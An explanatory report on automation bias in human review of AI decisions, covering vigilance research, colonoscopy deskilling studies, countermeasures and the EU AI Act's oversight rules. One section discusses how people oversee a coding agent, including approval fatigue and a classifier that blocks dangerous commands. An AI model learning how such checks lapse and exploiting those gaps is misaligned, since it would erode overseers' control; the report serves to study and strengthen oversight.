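| | First system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 decisions | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 60 | 2 |
| Share caught | 60% | 20% |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 8 |

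Review has become much weaker, but the number of errors that reach people has fallen by four fifths. Even with no reviewer, the better system would let through only ten errors. A falling catch rate alone therefore does not show that anyone is worse off.

Total harm also depends on how serious the remaining errors are. The eight would do as much harm as the 40 if they were five times as serious on average. Suppose four of the first system's errors are severe, such as leaving up a credible threat, and the better system still makes all four. If the reviewer catches severe errors at the same rate as minor ones, an average of 1.6 severe errors get through with the first system and 3.2 with the better one. If a severe error does 100 times as much harm as a minor one, total harm rises by almost two thirds, even though far fewer errors get through.

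The company could easily miss this, because two corrections in 1,000 decisions could come from a careful reviewer of an almost perfect system or a careless reviewer of a flawed one. To tell which, the company has to find the errors the reviewer missed, or plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Even if the company found all ten errors, the reviewer's two corrections would be compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

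### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Some of these misses may have happened because people pressed "no" out of habit and then noticed the target. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. However, Wolfe's group later found that in harder searches people still missed many rare targets, even when they could correct themselves.

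Professionals also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over several months, so that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half of the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. They knew that this session was an experiment, which may have made them more careful.

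An earlier experiment by David Gur and colleagues (2003) seems to contradict this. They varied how often chest images showed an abnormality, from 2% to 28%, and found no significant effect on how well readers told abnormal images from normal ones. The two results are compatible if rarity mainly changes how much evidence people want before they call something suspicious. Gur and colleagues' measure covers all such thresholds, so a stricter threshold alone would not affect it.

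Reviewers are partly right to want more evidence before overruling a more accurate system. Suppose one system makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and a better one makes 10, and a warning sign accompanies 60% of each system's wrong decisions and 5% of its right ones. A decision with the sign is wrong 57% of the time for the first system but only 11% of the time for the better one, because the better one makes so few errors. An attentive reviewer who overrules only decisions that are probably wrong will therefore catch 60 of the first system's errors and none of the better system's. Overruling every decision with the sign would fix six of the better system's errors but spoil about 50 correct decisions.

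This reasoning assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If missing an error is more than about eight times as harmful as wrongly overruling the system, the reviewer should still act on the sign. In many jobs the reviewer can also investigate further before deciding, so ignoring the sign altogether is harder to defend.

### Attention during a shift

Bainbridge wrote that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. She cited Norman Mackworth, whose volunteers in the 1940s watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second, with little further change over the rest of a two-hour watch. "Impossible" is too strong, because the volunteers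 still reported nearly three quarters of the double jumps after the first half hour.

A much larger trial, in the real work of English breast screening, found no decline in cancer detection as readers worked through a batch of mammograms. Two readers examine each woman's mammogram. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the second reader view some batches in the same order as the first and others in reverse, so that the two would not be tired on the same cases. If tired readers missed more cancers, reversing the order should have helped. Across about 1.2 million women, the readers found cancer in 0.88% of cases with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one. The readers had to decide on every image, as moderators do with flagged posts, and this may keep people more alert than waiting for a dial to jump.

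Doing other tasks at the same time can weaken review more than a long shift does. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with monitoring for their attention. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to track a target and manage fuel while supervising an automatic system that watched the engines. People noticed about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. They noticed nearly all of the failures when monitoring was their only task, so the failures themselves were not hard to see.

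People who look less often at a reliable system are not always complacent. Neville Moray argued that to show complacency, researchers must work out how often an ideal operator would look, then show that people look less often than that. By this standard, a low detection rate does not prove complacency, because even an ideal operator who divides their time sensibly will miss some failures.

Too little work may also weaken review. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that people's capacity for attention shrinks when their workload drops, so they have less available when something suddenly goes wrong. If they are right, taking away a reviewer's other tasks would help only up to a point.

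### Time pressure and shared responsibility

Some reviewers have too little time to check every decision properly. A moderator who must handle 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, the moderator can check only 240 of them. Unless something shows which ones to check, even a moderator who never makes a mistake will catch only about 24% of the errors. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call the missed errors automation bias, because the workload left no realistic chance to find them. Milder time pressure may do less damage. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists relied slightly more on the AI when rushed, but they did not abandon correct judgements more often.

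A company might respond by adding a second reviewer. If each catches 60% of errors independently of the other, together they will catch 84%. But each may relax because the other is there. If their individual rates fall to 35%, the pair will catch 58%, slightly fewer than one careful reviewer working alone.

Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch (2023) tested whether people relax in this way when their partner is a robot. They asked 42 people to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half saw boards that a robot had apparently already inspected and marked. Of five defects that the robot missed, people who worked after it found 3.3 on average, compared with 4.2 for those who worked alone, though the sample was small. The researchers also recorded where people looked. Both groups inspected about as much of each board and took about as long, so those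 who followed the robot seem to have looked less attentively.

A company that monitors how long its reviewers spend on each case could therefore miss the problem. Bainbridge made a similar point about plants that required operators to log readings so that they would stay attentive. She observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Doctors who became used to AI

The best-known study of how AI use affects professionals' own performance concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marked possible growths on the screen and was active on randomly chosen days.

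Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before an AI system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of six points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

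The fall is between an earlier and a later period, so this comparison is not randomised. The random schedule only determined which examinations used AI after the system arrived. Anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall. In one large change, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists instead. They performed 1,382 of these examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first.

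Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier schedule might have tired or rushed the doctors. He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones.

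In the second period, doctors using AI found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%, although an earlier trial had found that the same device raised detection by about a fifth. This suggests a broader change that lowered detection both with and without AI. The cause could be a change in the patients or the workload, or doctors searching less carefully whether or not the system was on.

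It is also unclear whether patients came to harm. The average number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). But advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could not rule out an increase or decrease of nearly half.

In his review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

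| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last phases, but this does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range includes a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

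Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in timing could explain why the two studies' results differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore be temporary, which would fit a change in habits better than a loss of skill. This would be only mildly reassuring for a hospital that keeps its AI, because its doctors would not get the break that seems to restore their performance.

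Few studies cover longer periods. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and co-workers in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and doctors who already found many adenomas continued to improve. Three years of data are more informative about lasting effects than three months, but doctors also improve with practice over that time, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

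### Agents that ask for permission

An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, can send requests for approval much faster. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was designed to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, gives a figure of 97%.

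A high approval rate does not by itself show automation bias, and neither does a doctor's high rate of agreement with an AI. A user who approves 97% of requests may have refused every dangerous one or none of them. Anthropic says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that the agent started making better requests.

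In a test using commands known to be dangerous, Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%), according to the software vendor Hyrax. The share the testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

The testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so fatigue cannot be the main problem. They may have failed to recognise the danger or never have read the requests closely, and rest breaks would do little about either. Hyrax presents the decline as a precise measurement of approval fatigue. The later figure fits that explanation, provided that the later commands were as easy to recognise as the earlier ones.

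The comparison with the classifier also needs the share of harmless commands that each blocked, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. The results come from the company that sells the product and wanted to replace manual approval, so an independent test would be valuable.

In Anthropic's data, users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. Hyrax infers that programmers read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex. That may be true, but a plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. If a plan had 16 independent choices, each acceptable 97% of the time, a user who applied the same standard to plans as to single requests would reject 39% of plans.

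Many users stop approving individual steps. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code proceed automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

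Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, and it could use a person's attention better than 50 routine approvals. However, a count of interruptions does not measure whether users stepped in before the agent did something harmful. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it, leaving a more trusting group of experienced users.

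In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a setting that approves steps automatically, with a classifier that checks each action before it runs. Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team plans in August. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge the actions the classifier flagged, perhaps after hours without reviewing anything, much like Bainbridge's operators when an alarm sounds.

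### Reviewing code that an AI has written

Programmers can also check the finished code, which matters more when they have not watched the agent write it. Neil Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, most of them with help from an AI assistant. People with the assistant generally wrote less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues (2023) found a much smaller effect among 58 students. Those with an assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate at most about 10% higher than those without. Participants in both experiments wrote code as well as checking it, so we cannot use the results to separate the assistant's mistakes from people's failure to notice them.

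Rosalia Tufano and colleagues asked 29 professional programmers to review programs with known faults, in some cases after a language model had reviewed them. Programmers who saw the model's review concentrated on the parts of the code it mentioned. Compared with those who worked unaided, they found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they saved no time. People had written the code, but a review could draw a programmer's attention away from faults in the same way when one AI tool checks another's work.

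Attention can fade within a single review. Enrico Fregnan and colleagues (2022) had 106 participants review changes to several files and varied the order of the files. Participants were less likely to find a fault in the last file than in the first. An agent that changes many files at once would put more code late in the review.

Agents may also increase the number of reviews. Anthropic says that business customers who use automatic approval complete about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of changes that a colleague usually checks before they become part of a program. Automatic approval may not have caused the whole increase, because those customers may already have been more productive. But if the number of pull requests rises by 25% and reviewers have no extra time, each pull request will get a fifth less review time on average.

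## Which countermeasures work, and what European law requires

The easiest way to stop people accepting an AI's wrong answers is to make them distrust it, but they will then reject more of its right answers too. A fair test of a countermeasure has to count both effects:

change in accuracy = *p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

*p* is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *G* is how much accuracy rises in those cases, and *L* is how much it falls when the AI is right. Many countermeasures also take time.

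### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If someone makes a judgement before seeing an AI's answer, that answer cannot anchor the judgement. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites earlier research in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation only after deciding for themselves.

However, they still see the recommendation before their final decision, and it can sway them then. In the experiments by Glickman and Sharot and by Recchia and colleagues, it swayed people who had already given their own answer.

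People can also become anchored to their own first answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, reviews two experiments that suggest people in a hurry tend to stay with whichever answer came first, their own or the AI's. A third experiment it reviews suggests that showing the AI's recommendation at the start may balance accuracy and speed better under time pressure.

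For *WhoSaidIt*, the multilingual labelling project, annotators judged each text before anyone considered the model's output. The researchers took this precaution because of evidence that suggestions can change labels, including Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. We can't tell from the project's labels how much difference it made. A language model had also helped experts refine the guidelines, so its interpretation of a label could still have reached the annotators through them.

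Judging first also leaves a record of people's own answers, which a company can use to count negative consultations. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) collecting such answers when time allows, to detect automation bias. But first answers are an imperfect baseline, because they can also drift towards the model's bias, as Glickman and Sharot found.

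### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance of an answer and makes a person think about the case. One form is having the person judge the case before seeing the AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of delaying an AI's advice on 199 crowdworkers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw them.

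The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove. The last row can be calculated from the other two because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (implied) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 where the AI was right. By the formula above, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong on more than about 21% of cases. If the AI was wrong on 5%, forcing would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. These estimates are rough because the 5-point loss comes from rounded averages and could be partly due to chance. Forcing could still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if following a wrong answer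 does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

The three forms did not differ significantly, so judging first had no clear advantage over waiting or clicking a button. Even with forcing, participants did much worse than people without AI on the meals that the AI got wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking (those with a high "need for cognition"), but this depends on the measure used. When the AI was wrong, these people's success rate at choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But on finding the right ingredient alone, the two groups improved by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

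The evidence that people dislike forcing is also weaker than later accounts suggest. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a trade-off in which the most effective interventions often seem frustrating or cumbersome. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their trust (3.72 and 3.91) and willingness to use the system often (3.62 and 3.78) did not differ significantly. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to perform worse when it was wrong, but that would happen with any design if people who trust the AI more follow more of its advice.

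Forcing interventions do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three of them failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition. One possible reason is that thinking harder helps only if the person can then recognise the right answer. Most people can work out which food on a plate contains the most carbohydrate, but predicting violence is difficult even with careful thought.

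### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to let people see when an AI's reasoning is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by having 1,626 crowdworkers judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer questions from an American law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people, so copying it would not give the best score.

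On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%. When they also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI, the score was 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations made no significant overall difference on the other two tasks either.

This average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the admission test, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped slightly when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes anyway and had learned to trust it less.

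Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people an explanation for only the AI's answer when the AI was confident, and explanations for both answers when it was not. People agreed with the AI less often when it was uncertain, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Recchia and colleagues had similarly mixed results when they showed people arguments for both answers.

Simple explanations can also mislead experts. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for written cases. Their accuracy fell when they received wrong recommendations with limited but easy-to-understand explanations.

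Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that such failures are not inevitable. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and many explanations take almost as much effort to check as the task itself. As a simple illustration, checking is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *v* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the AI is wrong, *d* is the probability that a check would reveal this, *v* is the value of correcting the mistake and *c* is the cost of checking. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check finds half of its mistakes and correcting one is worth £2, then a check is worth making only if it costs less than 10p. A more accurate AI reduces the benefit of checking, while a clear explanation can reduce its cost or make it more likely to reveal a mistake.

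Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five experiments, in which 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the mazes were easy, explanations made no difference to over-reliance on the AI, but they reduced it as the mazes became harder. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more. People also relied on the AI less when a correct answer paid more, whereas a bonus made no meaningful difference for the annotators in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

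Explanations work unusually well for mazes because checking whether a proposed route hits a wall is much easier than finding a route. People have no similar way to check a prediction that someone will reoffend, however clearly the AI states its reasons. Explanations therefore seem most useful when they point to evidence that a person can quickly verify, as the quotations from sources did in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

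Other ways of explaining a model or making it more transparent have produced contradictory results. Some of the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed found that information about a model's training data, intended use and known biases reduced automation bias, while others found no effect. Ziadeh and Knoche also warn of "customisation bias", in which people who can adjust a model trust its output too much because they think it reflects their own knowledge.

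### Displayed confidence

If an AI's stated confidence is accurate, people can use it to decide which cases to review. Suppose the discussion site's model is 95% confident about 80 posts and 60% confident about another 20, and is right that often in each group. It makes about 12 mistakes, four in the first group and eight in the second. If a moderator who is right 75% of the time decides the 20 uncertain posts on their own, the total falls to about nine.

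The other four mistakes remain, because the model was confident about them. As in active learning, a moderator guided by the model's confidence would rarely check the slang posts. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of the people who said they used the AI's confidence mentioned a threshold above which they tended to accept its answer, usually between 80% and 100%.

The measured benefits of showing people an AI's confidence or uncertainty are modest. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study did well when they saw the AI's confidence, but no group saw its answers without it, so the effect of the confidence display alone is unknown. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, adding a confidence figure to the explanation whenever the AI was uncertain made no significant difference. The clearest gain, though small, comes from the 2026 experiment in which an interface showed people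 where a model was uncertain about the boxes it had drawn around objects.

### Training and warnings

In a flight simulation study in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and two colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This may be because a wrong instruction reminds people of the training, whereas nothing prompts them to check when the aid gives no alert. Working with a partner reduced neither kind of error.

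Seeing an aid fail may help more than hearing that it can. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment was too small to show whether they would also follow fewer wrong diagnoses.

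The EDPS recommends showing operators examples of a system's failures and teaching them how to respond to the most common ones. It refers to research on such training but does not report how large the effect is or how long it lasts. A company would need to know both before relying on a single training session, because operators may go back to not checking after months of correct output.

Warnings alone have not stopped people from following bad advice. Researchers warned both Skitka's students and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, but both groups still followed it. Neither experiment had an unwarned group for comparison, so the warnings may have helped a little.

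### Planted errors with feedback

Airport security uses software called Threat Image Projection to keep screeners alert when real threats are rare. The software adds fictional weapons and other threats to X-ray images of bags at unpredictable moments, then tells screeners whether they found or missed each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests using similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions, but gives no measurement of how well such tests work.

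Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found some support for the idea in 2007. They gave people short practice blocks in which targets were common and every answer received feedback. This helped them keep finding targets when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. The practice probably made them more willing to report a target, which would also mean more false alarms.

Planted errors can also be used to measure how many errors a reviewer catches. If the discussion site adds 100 wrong flags to its moderators' work and they catch 60, the true catch rate for such errors is probably between 50% and 70%. Collecting as many real errors would take far longer if the model makes only ten errors per 1,000 decisions. At two minutes per check, the 100 planted flags would take over three hours of moderators' time. The company would also have to make sure that no one's post disappeared because a moderator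 missed a planted flag.

The main limitation is that a company can plant only errors it already knows about. If managers and moderators all mistake the slang for abuse, nobody will think to plant a false abuse flag on a harmless post that uses it. A high catch rate would then show that moderators were alert, but not that they judged the slang correctly.

### Annotators with different knowledge and views

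A shared error requires a different kind of remedy, because more attention will not help an annotator who does not know what a word means. In the earlier example, annotators mistook harmless slang for abuse 70% of the time. Suppose some annotators know the slang and make this mistake only 10% of the time. A majority vote of five would then give these results on the slang posts:

| Annotators who know the slang | Wrong majority |
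|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 84% |
| 1 of 5 | 68% |
| 2 of 5 | 43% |
| 3 of 5 | 14% |

One knowledgeable annotator makes a limited difference, because the other four can still outvote them. The company would do better to send posts containing the slang to a panel where most people understand it. It would have to find and pay such people, and recognise which posts to send them.

The benefit in this example comes from knowledge, not variety itself. The benefit of choosing annotators for their views is harder to judge. In 2022 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues built a system that predicts how individual annotators would label a comment and lets developers choose whose predicted labels count. When practitioners chose diverse "juries", 14% of the classifications changed, but this doesn't show that the new classifications were better.

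Choosing annotators for their scepticism about AI, as Beck and colleagues' results suggest, would help only if the model was wrong often enough.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets special duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These are either systems for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, or products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and their safety components. The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

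Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or market them under their own name, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

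The text requires the provider to make awareness possible, but it does not explicitly require them to show that people follow wrong advice less often.

Article 26 separately requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention automation bias.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Robert Williams's wrongful arrest shows a possible weakness in such a rule, because the examiner and the witness both picked him out from the same footage.

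### Why awareness may not be enough

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law gives the explicit duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the right ones. A provider controls the interface and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, training, tiredness and whether people have to answer for their decisions, and the deployer controls most of these. Even if a provider designed a careful interface for the discussion site's moderators, the site could still give them only 29 seconds per post.

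They also fear that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to add a notice about automation bias. The evidence on warnings suggests that such a notice would achieve little. Some of the more promising measures, such as giving reviewers more time, may reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it.

Enforcement would be difficult too. A court usually considers one decision or a few, but psychologists need many decisions to establish a bias. Suppose people make a certain mistake 30% of the time without AI and 60% of the time when the AI recommends it. If the advice never prevents the mistake, half of the people who made it after seeing the advice would have made it anyway, and a single case file may not show which half a person belongs to. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine evidence such as the reviewers' training and the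 time they spent on each decision.

Sometimes there is also no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which fails the provider's test. The human reviewer might still consider the result fair, since selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed ratios, so a court might disagree with either of them. It is hard to prove that a reviewer wrongly followed the system without agreeing on what the reviewer should have decided.

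Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier found little in its legislative history to explain why. The term was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. An opinion from the European Parliament referred to experiments on people's trust in AI, but the final text does not. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have been willing to accept human mistakes as long as machines did not gain the power to decide.

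That choice leaves out some of the biases that matter most for discrimination. An official who accepts warnings about immigrants but dismisses the same warnings about other people may not rely on the system too much overall. Telling this official to trust the system less could make things worse if the official then rejects more advice that favours immigrants. Laux and Ruschemeier warn more generally that focusing only on automation bias could encourage people to overcorrect.

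Parts of this criticism have good answers. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and Laux and Ruschemeier themselves argue that a notice that fails to make people aware would not satisfy it. They also think Article 26 can plausibly be read with Article 14 to require deployers to address the causes they control. The wording may be vague partly because the research is mixed. Forcing, explanations and displayed confidence have each worked in some experiments and failed in others, so a law that required one of them everywhere could do harm.

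### Whether oversight rules can legitimise faulty systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight required. He argued that the policies can therefore make matters worse, because an agency may adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm on the grounds that a person will review its decisions, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

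Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the proposal before the agency adopts the system. This would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of the individual reviewer.

The EDPS shares much of this concern and lists common assumptions about oversight that it considers false or too optimistic, including that reviewers know what to do, have the authority to disagree and can make up for a system's faults. One of its examples is a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Staff could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Teaching these staff about automation bias would not have given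 them the time or permission to change a category.

Unlike Green, the EDPS focuses on improving human oversight. It recommends enough time for review, protection for staff who overrule the system, regular audits and tests of attention. It also insists that oversight should be one safeguard among several and cannot justify a poor system. These recommendations are sensible, but most rest on general reasoning or examples rather than trials that measured their effect. The EDPS also recommends providing explanations, although it calls the assumption that they improve oversight doubtful and acknowledges that they can increase over-reliance.

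Another reply to Green is that human review sometimes works. In Allegheny County, child-welfare workers used information the algorithm lacked to resist miscalculated scores. This example answers his criticism but equally supports his demand for evidence, because it shows that the value of oversight depends on how it is arranged.

The AI Act also does not rely on oversight alone. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test their systems and meet accuracy requirements, so having a human reviewer does not legally excuse a faulty model. Green's objection applies more strongly to an exemption in Article 6. Some systems for the listed uses are not classed as high-risk if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only check a completed human assessment and are not meant to replace or influence it without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that such a system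 may still sway the reviewer, and that providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. Systems that profile individuals cannot use the exemption, which narrows the gap.

European data protection law restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing, and formally involving a person does not always avoid that restriction. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score could itself count as a solely automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

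### When the duties apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most of the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

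Much will depend on harmonised standards, the technical documents that explain how to meet the Act's requirements. Companies do not have to follow them, but a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The standards were still being prepared when Laux and Ruschemeier published their analysis in July 2025. In November 2025, the Commission cited delays to the standards when it proposed postponing the duties.

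Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that companies would have to consider all relevant biases and update their methods as evidence improves. The most rigorous option would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias before relying on it. They doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will require this for every high-risk system because of the cost. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest a checklist of known causes and remedies, verified by psychologists.
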